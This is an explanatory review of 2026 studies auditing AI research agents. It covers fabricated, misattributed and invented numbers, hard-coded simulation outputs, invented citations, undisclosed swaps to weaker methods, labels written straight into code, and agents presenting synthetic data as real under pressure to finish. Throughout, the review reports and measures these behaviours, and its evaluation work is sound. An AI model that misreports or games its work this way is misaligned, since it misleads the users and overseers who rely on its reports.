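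Auditors also can't determine intent from the logs. In one Kimi K3 run, a small test simulation missed the tolerance that the agent had set in advance. The plan called for an adjustment and a second test. Instead, the agent switched to a weaker test based only on trends and described this fallback as part of its original plan. Lee and colleagues record the substitution but decline to infer that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The files would look the same whether the agent was covering up a failure, had lost track of its plan after hundreds of steps, or had read an ambiguous clause generously.

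Run length has no detectable association with integrity when each agent is compared only with itself. The median paper that failed the integrity check took 9.2 hours, against 2.3 for the median paper that passed, but the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Lee and colleagues measured the association within each agent using Somers' D, which runs from −1 (longer runs always score lower) through 0 (no relation) to 1. It was −0.02 for integrity, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.18. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a regression. A run twice as long met about 3.6 percentage points fewer of the integrity criteria without controls, but the difference shrank to about 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero, with controls for the agent and the task. These results give no sign that stopping an agent sooner would make its report more accurate.

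### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the 135 papers to find out whether unsupported numbers were more often fabricated or misattributed.

The judge found that papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code matched the description, 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, and 26% of those on what the agent had actually run. They failed only 1% of the criteria on hard-coded values. Many of the mismatches were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs record 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Agents varied widely on whether the code matched the description. Astra failed none of these criteria, Sol failed 16%, Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and the other six agents failed between 56% and 84%.

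Annotators then looked for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors and traced 158 to the right result. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are in the files but misattributed.

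Some of the examples are clear. In one paper, the agent reported a fidelity (a measure of how close a quantum state is to the intended one) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the method the new one was supposed to improve on. In another, the agent reported a number as an average error, but its files list that number as a standard deviation from a different run. Elsewhere, it presented the result for a single random seed as the mean over several.

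The estimate of four in five probably overstates misattribution, however, because an invented number can match one of the thousands of numbers in the agents' folders by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested for this by adding seven to the last digit of reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and searching for the altered values. About 88% of them still matched something. In one of their examples of a wrong source, the reported number is an overhead factor of 1.57, and the matching line in the files records that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent seems unlikely to have copied its result from a timer, so the number may have had no source.

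A number with no traceable source isn't necessarily invented. Some of the six numbers that the annotators couldn't find were quoted from earlier literature, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing and never saved them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't classify any of the six as fabricated. Their labels are strong evidence that agents often misplace real results, but weaker evidence of how rarely agents invent them.

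An automatic checker also searched the result files of 99 of the papers for the 14,577 numbers they reported. It certified a number if the surrounding words matched too. It certified 76% of Astra's numbers and 63% of Sol's. For the other seven agents, the share ranged from only 8% for Fable 5 to 17% for Kimi K3, and the ranking did not follow price. These shares are lower bounds, since the checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that a person can trace.

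Opus 5.5 is unusual because the judge rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers could be traced, so it looked mainly at the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer the hypothesis that Opus 5.5 reports those correctly and is less careful with the rest. A manual reading of 14 uncertified numbers is consistent with this, as some traced to a result and others appear in no file. Confirming the hypothesis would take a labelled sample of Opus 5.5's numbers.

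The share of numbers that match nothing in the result files is a closer measure of invention, and the cheaper agents did worst on it. It was 6.6% for DeepSeek, 6.1% for Kimi and 5.1% for GLM, compared with 3.2% to 4.5% for the three older Claude models and about 1% for Opus 5.5, Sol and Astra. The difference between the open-weight and older Claude models is modest, and it depends partly on how much each agent saved, because a folder with more numbers produces more accidental matches. The checker also had to skip the largest submissions, which left only four of Astra's 15 papers.

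### A judge from another company

GPT-6 Astra, the judge in *Into the Unknown*, graded its own papers as well as those of other models, and its own ranked first. Language models sometimes favour their own writing, so the result needs checking with another judge. Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to read some of the papers, and the judge's verdicts matched all 41 of theirs on whether a paper had met its scientific goal. That agreement doesn't show whether the judge grades integrity fairly or favours its own papers, because the scientists' verdicts covered only the science, in papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol.

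Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, using the same instructions and criteria. They had chosen the sample to include some papers that Astra had passed. Astra had passed 6 of the 30 on integrity. Opus 5.5 passed 12, including 7 that Astra had failed, and failed 1 that Astra had passed. The table gives the average share of integrity criteria that each group of agents failed.

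| Agents from | Papers | Failed, Astra as judge | Failed, Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight makers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the three groups in the same order, and a Claude model also rated the OpenAI papers as the cleanest, so Astra's bias towards itself is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. But pass and fail counts such as "114 of 135 failed" depend on which model does the grading, and nobody has reviewed the disagreements by hand to see which judge was right.

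The choice of judge matters more for the comparison between cheap and expensive models. The open-weight agents failed about 1.7 times as many criteria as the Anthropic agents with Astra as judge, and about three times as many with Opus 5.5. So the near tie between the open-weight models and the older Claude models might disappear with a different judge. Opus 5.5 was most lenient relative to Astra on the Anthropic group's papers, which include some of its own. It may have favored models from its own maker, but with only 30 papers that difference between groups could be due to chance. The two judges also worked in different harnesses with different access to the files, so the model may not be the only reason they disagreed.

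### When the agent chooses its own experiments

In an earlier audit, the cheaper agent did much worse. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Given a broad topic in computer science, such as computer vision or operating systems, each agent chose the question, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Each wrote 39 papers. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its files, with help from AI reviews.

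Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch between the paper and the files in 5% of the Codex papers, 31% of the Claude papers and 77% of the Kimi papers. As in *Into the Unknown*, a mismatch can be anything from an invented result to a setting that differs from the code. But they report that Kimi often invented results or gave scores for baselines it had never run, while Claude did so occasionally, when an experiment had failed. Fake references (citations of works that don't exist, or with invented authors or incorrect details) appeared in 8% of the Codex papers, 36% of the Claude papers and 72% of the Kimi papers.

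Kimi also planned more than it carried out. It averaged 13.2 planned experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude and 5.7 for Codex, but its runs were the shortest. Per planned experiment, it spent about a quarter as much time as either of the others. In a third of its papers, its work differed from the plan or from the finished paper, such as when a baseline was missing from the code. Codex often called its papers pilot studies and kept them small. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of Codex's papers too limited to support much of a conclusion, but Codex had fewer gaps to fill with invented numbers.

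This may partly explain why the two audits disagree. An agent that picks its own topic can avoid false claims by promising little, but in *Into the Unknown* the scientists' specification fixed how much the agent had to do. Under that requirement, the older Claude models misreported about as often as the open-weight ones. The audits also covered different generations of models, with Kimi K2.5 in one and Kimi K3 in the other. Price doesn't fully explain even Zhang and colleagues' results, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were both leading models, yet one had six times as many mismatched papers as the other.

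An automatic reviewer that read only the papers ranked the agents differently. It gave Claude Code the highest average score of the three, 5.45 out of 10, about the same as an average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. It gave Codex 4.93, although Codex had by far the fewest mismatches.

### FabScore and a broader meaning of fabrication

Chen and colleagues built FabScore to check papers claim by claim. They collected 144 AI-written papers that came with code. A coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, then extracted 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results. For each claim, the agent looked for contradictions between the paper, the code and any saved logs. If that was inconclusive, it ran the experiment. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not decide on 28.8%, and judged 21.2% to be fabricated.

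That figure needs care, because FabScore counts any conflict between a paper and its code or results as fabrication. Chen and colleagues divide these conflicts into three types:

- Data fabrication (99 claims): the code did not use the data described in the paper. In about two-thirds of these cases it used made-up data in place of a real dataset.
- Experiment fabrication (1,174 claims): the code did not carry out the procedure described. In 45% of these cases, a simulated or hard-coded value stood in for part of the experiment. In most of the others, the code contained a wrong formula or did things in a different order.
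- Result fabrication (206 claims): the reported number differed from the one that the code produced. Nearly always, it conflicted with a log that the agent itself had saved.

In the narrower sense of fabrication used here, the clearest cases are made-up data and simulated or hard-coded values, which together account for about 590 claims, or 8% of the total. Wrong formulas are classed as mistakes, and numbers from the wrong log as misattribution. In one paper with fabricated results, the agent reported that its method succeeded 85.5% of the time, but its script had only added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 and never measured success. The true share of fabrications is somewhat uncertain because a language model sorted the claims by cause, and some of the conflicts with saved logs could also be fabrications.

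The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. The rates differ greatly between these four sources. The fourth column below excludes claims that FabScore could not check.

| Source | Claims judged fabricated | Claims it could not check | Fabricated, of those it could check | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
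| AI Scientist (2024) | 14% | 4% | 14% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 51% | 7% | 55% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 12% | 69% | 37% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 54% | 17% | 64% | 82% |
| FARS (2026) | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% | 10% |

FabScore could not check most of the claims in the accepted conference papers, which is the main reason their fabrication rate was only 12%. Among the claims it could check, more than a third were fabricated under its broad definition.

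These numbers can't be used to rank today's models. AI Scientist ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and MLR-Agent on models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now far behind current models. The models behind the conference papers and FARS are unknown. The results also don't separate cheaper from more expensive models within each system.

The comparison suggests that the set-up can matter more than the model. AI Scientist used the older models, yet its rate was about a quarter of MLR-Agent's. Chen and colleagues point out that AI Scientist gave its models working code to edit and fixed datasets, whereas MLR-Agent had to build open-ended experiments from scratch. Starting with a working experiment may make a model less likely to invent results, but the two systems also worked on different problems, which could explain the difference.

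FabScore is reliable when it judges a claim fabricated, but it misses many mismatches. Human experts reviewed 144 claims it had judged fabricated in 30 papers and confirmed 142. Chen and colleagues also tried Codex as the checker on the same papers. Codex raised more false alarms, but the experts confirmed 270 of its findings. The version used for the full audit must therefore have missed at least 128 real mismatches in those papers, so the overall rate of 21.2% is probably too low by FabScore's own definition.

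The very low rate for FARS has a different limitation, because an accurate report can describe a bad experiment. *FARS* (2026), the paper that describes the system, reports 282 reviews that compared FARS papers with their code, logs and raw outputs. The most common integrity problem was experimental design (22.7%), which included unfair comparisons and the omission of runs that had turned out badly. Contradictory numbers within a paper came next (13.1%). If an agent runs ten versions of an experiment and reports only the best one, a check against the code and logs can still confirm that the number is real and comes from the right run.

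## Step-by-step readings of how runs go wrong

A finished paper and its folder can show that a number has no source, but they don't always show how the agent came to write it. Finding that out means reading the run from the first command to the final report, as several groups did in 2026. In the runs they describe, an invented number often starts with a step that failed or took too long. The agent substitutes something easier, then reports the result as if the original step had worked.

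Cheaper and more expensive models both take shortcuts, but how often they invent results varies more from model to model. Some cheaper models do it more often. In the largest comparison, however, one small model rarely invented results, and the model that did so most often was from the top of its maker's range.

### From a failed simulation to a finished file

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the numerical results. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, so they knew what the output should look like. The agents had to write the simulation from scratch, run it, and save the results as data files in a fixed format. The instructions prohibited hard-coded outputs.

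In several tasks, the run went wrong in the same order:

1. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, which crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent filled the data files using a simplified formula, fixed values or a curve fitted by hand.
3. The files had the right names and columns, so they looked like the output of a simulation.

One task used a method called DMRG, which calculates the properties of a chain of interacting quantum particles. It starts with a warm-up stage, followed by repeated sweeps along the chain that refine the answer. The agent's code contained all the expected parts, but its "sweep" stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures drew exponential curves from constants the agent had typed in, without using the simulation. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

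Qiu and colleagues report scores averaged over three runs per task, but they don't count fabrications by model. OpenCode, in the table, is an open-source harness.

| Agent | Completeness of files | Accuracy of data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 92% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 90% | 16% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 81% | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 84% | 9% | 19% |
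| MiniMax 2.7 in OpenCode | 86% | 10% | 18% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 67% | 11% | 18% |

Every agent was much better at delivering files than at getting the numbers right. Fabrication tended to occur where data accuracy was very low, and the open-weight models had the lowest accuracy, so they may have fabricated more. The scores aren't enough to establish this, because honest mistakes also produce wrong data. Qiu and colleagues say the most widespread problem was errors in turning formulas into code. In one task, a missing factor of *i* (the square root of −1) turned a whole array of results into invalid values.

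These mistakes often raise no error message, so the agent has to notice that the output makes no sense. Qiu and colleagues saw agents do this very rarely. Agents usually accepted the output, and in the worst cases they fabricated a replacement.

They attribute the fabrication to instructions losing influence during a long run. An agent reads the ban on hard-coded outputs at the start, spends hours writing and debugging, and gradually drifts towards whatever will produce the required files. This fits the sequence of events, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the ban late in the run. Lee and colleagues found no link between a run's length and its integrity when they compared each agent only with itself, which is some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. An agent might also remember the ban but break it because the alternative is an empty file.

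### Smaller steps in place of the required ones

Many substitutions are subtler than typing in a constant. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce published work, mainly in machine learning. Their system, ABE-Ralph, records the required data, method and comparisons before the agent starts, then checks the results, the logic and the code. The agents' programs ran robustly in 93% of the attempts, but only 13 of the 30 attempts were free of shortcuts and omissions.

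| Problem | Runs (of 30) |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped before finishing the required experiments | 16 |
| The agent changed the experiment without reporting it | 6 |
| The agent replaced the core method with something trivial | 5 |
| The experiment was so small that it reversed the conclusion | 4 |
| The numbers were right but had non-standard labels | 2 |

Seventeen runs had at least one problem, and 16 of those were incomplete, so nearly every run with a replaced method or an altered experiment was also unfinished. This is direct evidence that the two failures occur together, although it doesn't show which came first in each run.

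In one run, the agent had to build a system that retrieves passages and uses a language model to write an answer from them. The part that writes the answers failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a lookup that matched exact strings, which reproduced the expected scores without any training. In another run, the download of a pretrained summarisation model failed, so the agent trained one from scratch, which made the comparison with the original paper invalid. The agent did compute both scores, but it used the wrong systems, so the errors are closer to misattribution than to making up numbers.

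When an agent runs out of memory or computing time, it may use less data, train for less time or lower the resolution of the images. Unless the report discloses the change, readers will assume the result tests the original method. In the small-scale runs, simple image models beat U-Net, a well-known design for dividing images into regions, which is the opposite of the original paper's main claim. These results were real, but they came from a much smaller experiment than the original.

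These counts from Yu and colleagues pool all the runs, so they don't show whether cheaper models took more shortcuts. Strong models do take some. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both leading models at the time. The task was to analyse videos of fruit flies whose neurons researchers had switched on with light. Its seven stages run from tracking each fly to testing statistically whether the light changed how the flies walk.

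Opus in Claude Code passed all three attempts when it was given the final test as a separate job with correct inputs, but none when it was given the whole pipeline. Across 12 runs of the whole pipeline, the two models together detected 1 of 48 significant effects.

Horstmann and colleagues read the code and found that the agents had done less at each stage than when that stage was the whole task. Opus trained its networks for fewer rounds. GPT-5.4 left out data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), which it had used every time in the separate version of the same task. When the prompt gave only the final goal, the agents merged the middle stages or replaced them with simpler ones.

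In four of these cuts, an agent stopped training early because it mistook processor time for elapsed time. A program running on many processors at once accumulates processor time much faster than elapsed time, so the agent concluded that training had taken 13 to 42 times longer than it had. Someone reading only the final report could not distinguish this mistake from laziness or a deliberate shortcut.

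The agents also made poor use of pictures. In the fly-tracking stage, they drew their results over the video, as a scientist would, then missed obvious errors or explained them away. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) describes a similar weakness in runs by Opus 4.6 on physics papers. In the 61 sessions inspected, the agent never opened a figure it had just made, noticed a problem and redid it. An agent that doesn't notice a broken result has no reason to stop and report it, so some false reports start with poor checking.

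### Experiments bought and not used

Small models made a different kind of error in *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026). The agent searches a simulated medical database of 54,000 people for the proteins that cause a heart disease. A hidden model generates the data, so the researchers know the right answer. The agent has at most 30 turns and, in two-thirds of its episodes, a budget for simulated laboratory experiments. Nine models each ran 60 episodes in the same minimal harness.

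Claude Opus 5 averaged 40.0 points out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.4, Claude Sonnet 5 21.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 12.9. Five small open-weight models averaged between 0.8 and 7.4.

Haiku ordered experiments in 18 of its 40 eligible episodes, but its later code referred to a result in only 11 of them. The other eight models together did so in 113 of 125 episodes. Timing is a simpler explanation for many of the missing references than agents ignoring their results. In 16 of the 19 episodes without a reference, across all models, the agent ordered the experiment in the same turn as its final submission, so the episode ended before the result arrived. These 16 must include at least four of Haiku's seven cases, because the other models account for only 12 of the 19.

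The harness was partly at fault, because its instructions invited agents to revise a provisional submission, but it treated the first valid submission as final. Two episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly, when the agent made an empty submission before seeing results it had paid for.

Other errors can't be explained by timing, because the run already contained the evidence against the claim. Haiku and two of the small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Devstral Small, named a total of 25 proteins as causes of the disease, each after an experiment that suppressed that protein had shown no effect.

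Two of the small models also filled in answers they should have worked out. For each protein, the agent must predict whether a treatment that improves the disease will also improve survival. Margolis and colleagues examined three episodes that scored 75 points and identified exactly the right proteins. In two of them, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the favourable label directly into their code. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote in whether a drug should block or activate each protein. Both models received full marks for these parts because the scoring covers only the final claims. In the third episode, Haiku cited its experimental results as evidence.

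Three selected episodes can't show how often such failures occur, but a wider count suggests that some small models label proteins beneficial by default. Every simulated database contains a protein that makes heart scans look better but shortens survival. When Opus 5 and Sol proposed this protein as a target, they usually warned that it would harm patients (30 of 44 times for Opus and 16 of 25 for Sol). Haiku and GPT-OSS-20B labelled it beneficial every time they proposed it. This doesn't prove that they skipped the analysis, because a poor analysis could lead to the same answer.

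Small models also left work unfinished. Devstral Small reached the 30-turn limit in 53 of its 60 episodes, largely because it kept reloading the data and repeating earlier calculations.

### Which failures differ between models

The largest of these studies is AutoResearchEval, from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It ran eight agents on the same 100 tasks, for 800 runs averaging 92 steps each. For each task, the agent receives the background and the unresolved problem from a published study, but not the study's findings. It then plans an investigation, searches the literature, runs code, writes a report and reviews its own work.

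Human experts read complete runs and grouped the failures they saw into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the logs, code and data then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs. It found overclaiming, which includes hiding negative results, in 78.1% of the runs, and a mismatch between the code and the described method in 72.1%.

The table compares two Claude models with two smaller ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last column gives the range for the other four, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7-Max. Each model had 100 runs, so the numbers are also percentages.

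| Failure | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources or untraceable data | 17 | 19 | 61 | 37 | 13–25 |
| Invented citations or experimental steps in the report | 14 | 27 | 66 | 58 | 22–44 |
| Invented results | 3 | 3 | 6 | 23 | 6–36 |
| Gave up too early | 7 | 6 | 44 | 17 | 9–23 |
| Superficial review of its own work | 18 | 33 | 60 | 54 | 36–41 |
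| Overclaiming | 86 | 77 | 69 | 88 | 72–81 |
| Code does not match the described method | 63 | 74 | 54 | 72 | 70–87 |
| Conclusion does not follow from the results | 80 | 75 | 73 | 81 | 72–81 |
| Circular tests or shortcuts | 65 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 64–74 |
| Found a serious flaw but did not fix it | 84 | 82 | 87 | 60 | 84–92 |

The two smaller models did much worse on invented sources, invented citations or steps, and superficial review, but no worse overall on the most common failures. Opus 4.8 overclaimed more often than GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 mini's code matched its description more often than any other model's. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' audit, in which expensive and cheap models misdescribed their work about equally often, while the few hard-coded results came from open-weight models.

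One run shows how a report can mislead without inventing results. The agent compared a neural network with a simple method for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load, and found that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", yet it left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract. In 82.5% of all runs, agents found a serious flaw and delivered the report without fixing it.

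A MiniMax run about company ratings shows how invented evidence can appear in the log. The report cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the primary source for six scores, but the log shows no request for that page. The agent had tried to fetch other Volkswagen pages and failed.

#### Invented results and early stopping

How often models invented results doesn't follow the order that price or size would predict. GPT-5 mini did so in 6 runs, which is hard to distinguish from the 3 for Opus and Sonnet, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 23. GPT-5 mini also gave up early in 44 runs, so it may have had fewer chances to invent anything. But that can't explain the whole gap with Gemini, because even if all 6 cases came from the other 56 runs, the rate among those runs would be only 11%.

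Comparing the six models that ran in Claude Code is fairer because they shared a harness, although Anthropic built it and may have suited it to its own models. Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Sonnet 5 invented results in 3 runs each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 in 6, MiniMax M3 in 19, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 29 and Qwen3.7-Max in 36. Qwen3.7-Max did worst despite being at the top of Alibaba's range. Fei and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' capability, but they did not test this separately from how each company trains its models.

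Mid-price models also stop early, and stopping early does not always lead to invented results. In one Sonnet 5 run, the agent had to estimate how well hearts pump from ultrasound videos. It chose a sound method, carefully measured how long training would take, and started the training in the background. It then ended its turn to wait for the harness to resume it later. Instead, the session closed, which stopped the training, and the agent delivered no predictions. The system recorded the run as a success because the program had exited without an error.

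#### Different harnesses for the small models

The comparison between tiers has a serious weakness because the two models with the most invented sources are also the only two that used a different harness. GPT-5 mini ran in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI, while the other six models ran in Claude Code.

Changing the harness can alter results considerably. GPT-5.3-Codex did better in Codex than in OpenCode on the physics papers, but Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 did better in OpenCode on social science papers. They traced OpenCode's advantage to its much greater use of tokens.

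Two other patterns suggest that literature search was part of the problem. GPT-5 mini cited real sources that didn't support its claims in only 4 runs and Gemini in 7, compared with 17 to 29 for the other models. The two small models also had fewer runs in which the agent found useful knowledge and then failed to apply it. An agent can make these mistakes only if it has found real sources, so both small models may have found fewer. The harness could have caused that, or the models could have searched less. Running GPT-5 mini and a larger model in the same harness would help distinguish these explanations.

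### How reliable the readings are

Reading a run in order can reveal that a crash came before a made-up file, but the resulting counts depend on who labels the runs. Three experts labelled 50 of the AutoResearchEval runs, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 after five rounds of refining the definitions. The AI judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 on individual patterns and 0.83 when Fei and colleagues grouped the patterns into four broad causes.

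The judge caught about 81% of the failures the experts found, and the experts had also found about 85% of the failures it flagged. A simpler judge, Claude Opus 5 reading only the transcript in a single pass, caught 64% and had a kappa of 0.53, so access to the files clearly helps. But the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the definitions, so agreement on new runs could be lower.

Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each pattern, so the judge might be excellent at finding a script that contradicts a report but poor at deciding whether a review was "superficial". Small differences, such as 3 invented results versus 6, are well within the judge's likely error. A difference of 3 versus 36 is much harder to explain as judge error, unless the judge treats some models' runs differently.

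The judge also had to list a minimum number of problems. An automatic checker normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28, and the next attempt had to list at least five more than the last. The rule was meant to prevent shallow reviews, but it pushes the judge to find fault with good runs. It probably raises the rates of common, loosely defined failures such as overclaiming, and it may make strong and weak models look more alike than they are. The similar rates of overclaiming across tiers are therefore weaker evidence than the large differences in invented results.

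Two readings of the same runs can also produce different counts. In DrugTargetWorld, a strong analysis uses genetic differences between people to test whether a protein causes the disease. An audit of the executed code found such calculations in 41 of Opus 5's 60 episodes and 29 of Sol's. In a separate reading of the full runs, which used a broader criterion, Opus based its answer mainly on this method in 57 episodes and Sol in 50. Margolis and colleagues used AI assistants to develop the code audit and treat its classifications as fallible measurements.

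## Experiments in which the task cannot be done as asked

Models run into different obstacles, which makes their logs hard to compare. A count of a weaker model's invented results reflects both how often it got stuck and what it did next. Several groups avoided this problem in 2026 by giving every model the same obstacle. They emptied a data file, cut a tool's output short, or changed one number so that a problem no longer had a solution. Stopping and reporting the obstacle is then a correct response, and any ordinary-looking result is suspect.

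In these experiments, newer models usually stopped more often than older ones, and price did not reliably predict which models would stop. The wording of the instructions, and whether the model had an easy way to report a problem, sometimes mattered more than the choice of model.

An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on impossible ones. The most informative experiments therefore include a solvable version of each task, to check that the agent stops only when the task is impossible.

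### An empty file and an order to finish

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 scenarios, three for each of 11 kinds of research misconduct. In one, the agent has to recommend maintenance for industrial machines from a file of sensor readings, but the file contains only column headings. In another, it has to analyse interviews with a particular Anthropic model, but it has no key to access that model. Seven models attempted every scenario once in the same minimal harness, for a total of 231 runs. The agent could end a run by declaring the task done or by quitting with an explanation. The researchers graded the reports and logs by hand, using checklists they had written beforehand.

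The study found misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). Another 43 runs had no misconduct but were incomplete or badly done. The headline figure, integrity problems in 34.2% of runs, combines the two groups, so it is not a rate of invented results. Some of the misconduct also didn't involve invented results, because the checklists cover other faults, such as presenting a correlation as a cause.

| Model | Runs with misconduct (of 33) | Rate |
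|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 3 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 (open) | 6 | 18% |
| GLM 5 Pro (open) | 7 | 21% |
| Kimi 2.5 Pro (open) | 12 | 36% |

Misconduct occurred in 21% of runs by the four open-weight models and 8% of runs by the three closed models. Kimi accounts for much of that gap. Without it, the open-weight rate falls to 16%, and chance could explain the remaining difference. The order within each group doesn't follow tier. Sonnet, a mid-price model, had the lowest count, and DeepSeek had fewer cases than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

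Several of the 33 scenarios can be completed honestly, although Yang and colleagues describe admitting failure as the only correct response in all of them. One asks the agent to pick four of twenty benchmarks, train a model on each and report the scores. An agent can do this without cheating if it doesn't pick only the easy ones. Such scenarios test whether an agent cheats when it has no need to, and the models rarely did. None of them misused test data or reported only the flattering metrics in the scenarios designed to tempt them to do so.

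#### What happened when the data were missing

The clearest test of whether models invent results is a follow-up on the three missing-data scenarios. One is the empty sensor file, another asks for a year-long electricity forecast from a single week of readings, and the third asks for an analysis of ocean measurements, many of which are blank. Each model ran each scenario three times under the original instructions and three times under gentler ones.

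The original instructions strongly pressured the agent to finish. They prohibited "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty", and told the agent that nobody would answer questions. The gentler version removed these orders but still asked for a full report with figures. The table shows how many runs had the agent making synthetic data, and in how many of those it also did not disclose this.

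| Model | Made data, with pressure (of 9) | Undisclosed | Made data, without pressure (of 9) | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM 5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Kimi 2.5 Pro | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 36 of 63 | 13 | 35 of 63 | 2 |

Removing the pressure barely changed how often agents made data, but it cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% of runs to 3.2%. As a share of the runs in which the agent made data, the fall was from 36% to 6%. So the orders to finish mainly affected whether the agent admitted what it had done. (GLM's three disclosures for the ocean data without pressure were only partial. Counting them as undisclosed would raise the 6% to 14%.)

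According to the abstract, all seven models generated synthetic data, but the run-by-run tables in the appendix show none for GPT-5.2 in any of its 18 runs. One of GPT-5.2's two misconduct cases in the main experiment did come from a missing-data scenario, however. Under pressure, the other six models generated synthetic data every time they had the empty sensor file or the ocean measurements. None did so for the electricity forecast, where they had a week of real readings to analyse. The overall rate of 57% therefore averages near-universal invention in two scenarios with none in the third.

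Dishonesty is not a fair explanation for all of this. An agent told never to stop because of missing data, and then given no data, has contradictory instructions, and generating substitute data is one way to follow them. But the instructions did not require the agent to hide the substitution. They also cannot explain why six of the seven models still generated data after the researchers removed those instructions, which is better evidence for completion bias.

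Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest misconduct count, but when given the empty sensor file, it reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows of readings. It gave an average vibration of 3.50 mm per second, named four machines that were not in the file, and issued a maintenance schedule for them. In one of its three repeat runs, it disclosed that the data were synthetic. Under pressure, all seven models were inconsistent about disclosure in this scenario, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a model will admit to inventing data.

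The researchers labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well two graders would agree. They tried to automate the grading with a language model, but its accuracy stayed below 85%.

#### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Some agents noticed the obstacle but carried on. In one scenario, a shop chain sets each month's ad budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so ads and sales rise together whether or not the ads work. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a code comment about a method that might deal with this, but then used an ordinary regression and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%.

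*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found the same pattern with multiple-choice science questions. The researchers removed the data that supported the correct answer and ran the agents again. Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit. The agents said the remaining data were not enough to answer the question in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they gave the expected answer anyway. The answer may be correct because the model learned it in training, but a reader would wrongly take it as a finding from the data.

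### Solvable problems and their flawed twins

Yang and colleagues did not test whether the models could have done the same tasks with good data. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) addresses this gap with pairs of mechanics problems that are identical except for one number or assumption, which makes the second problem physically impossible.

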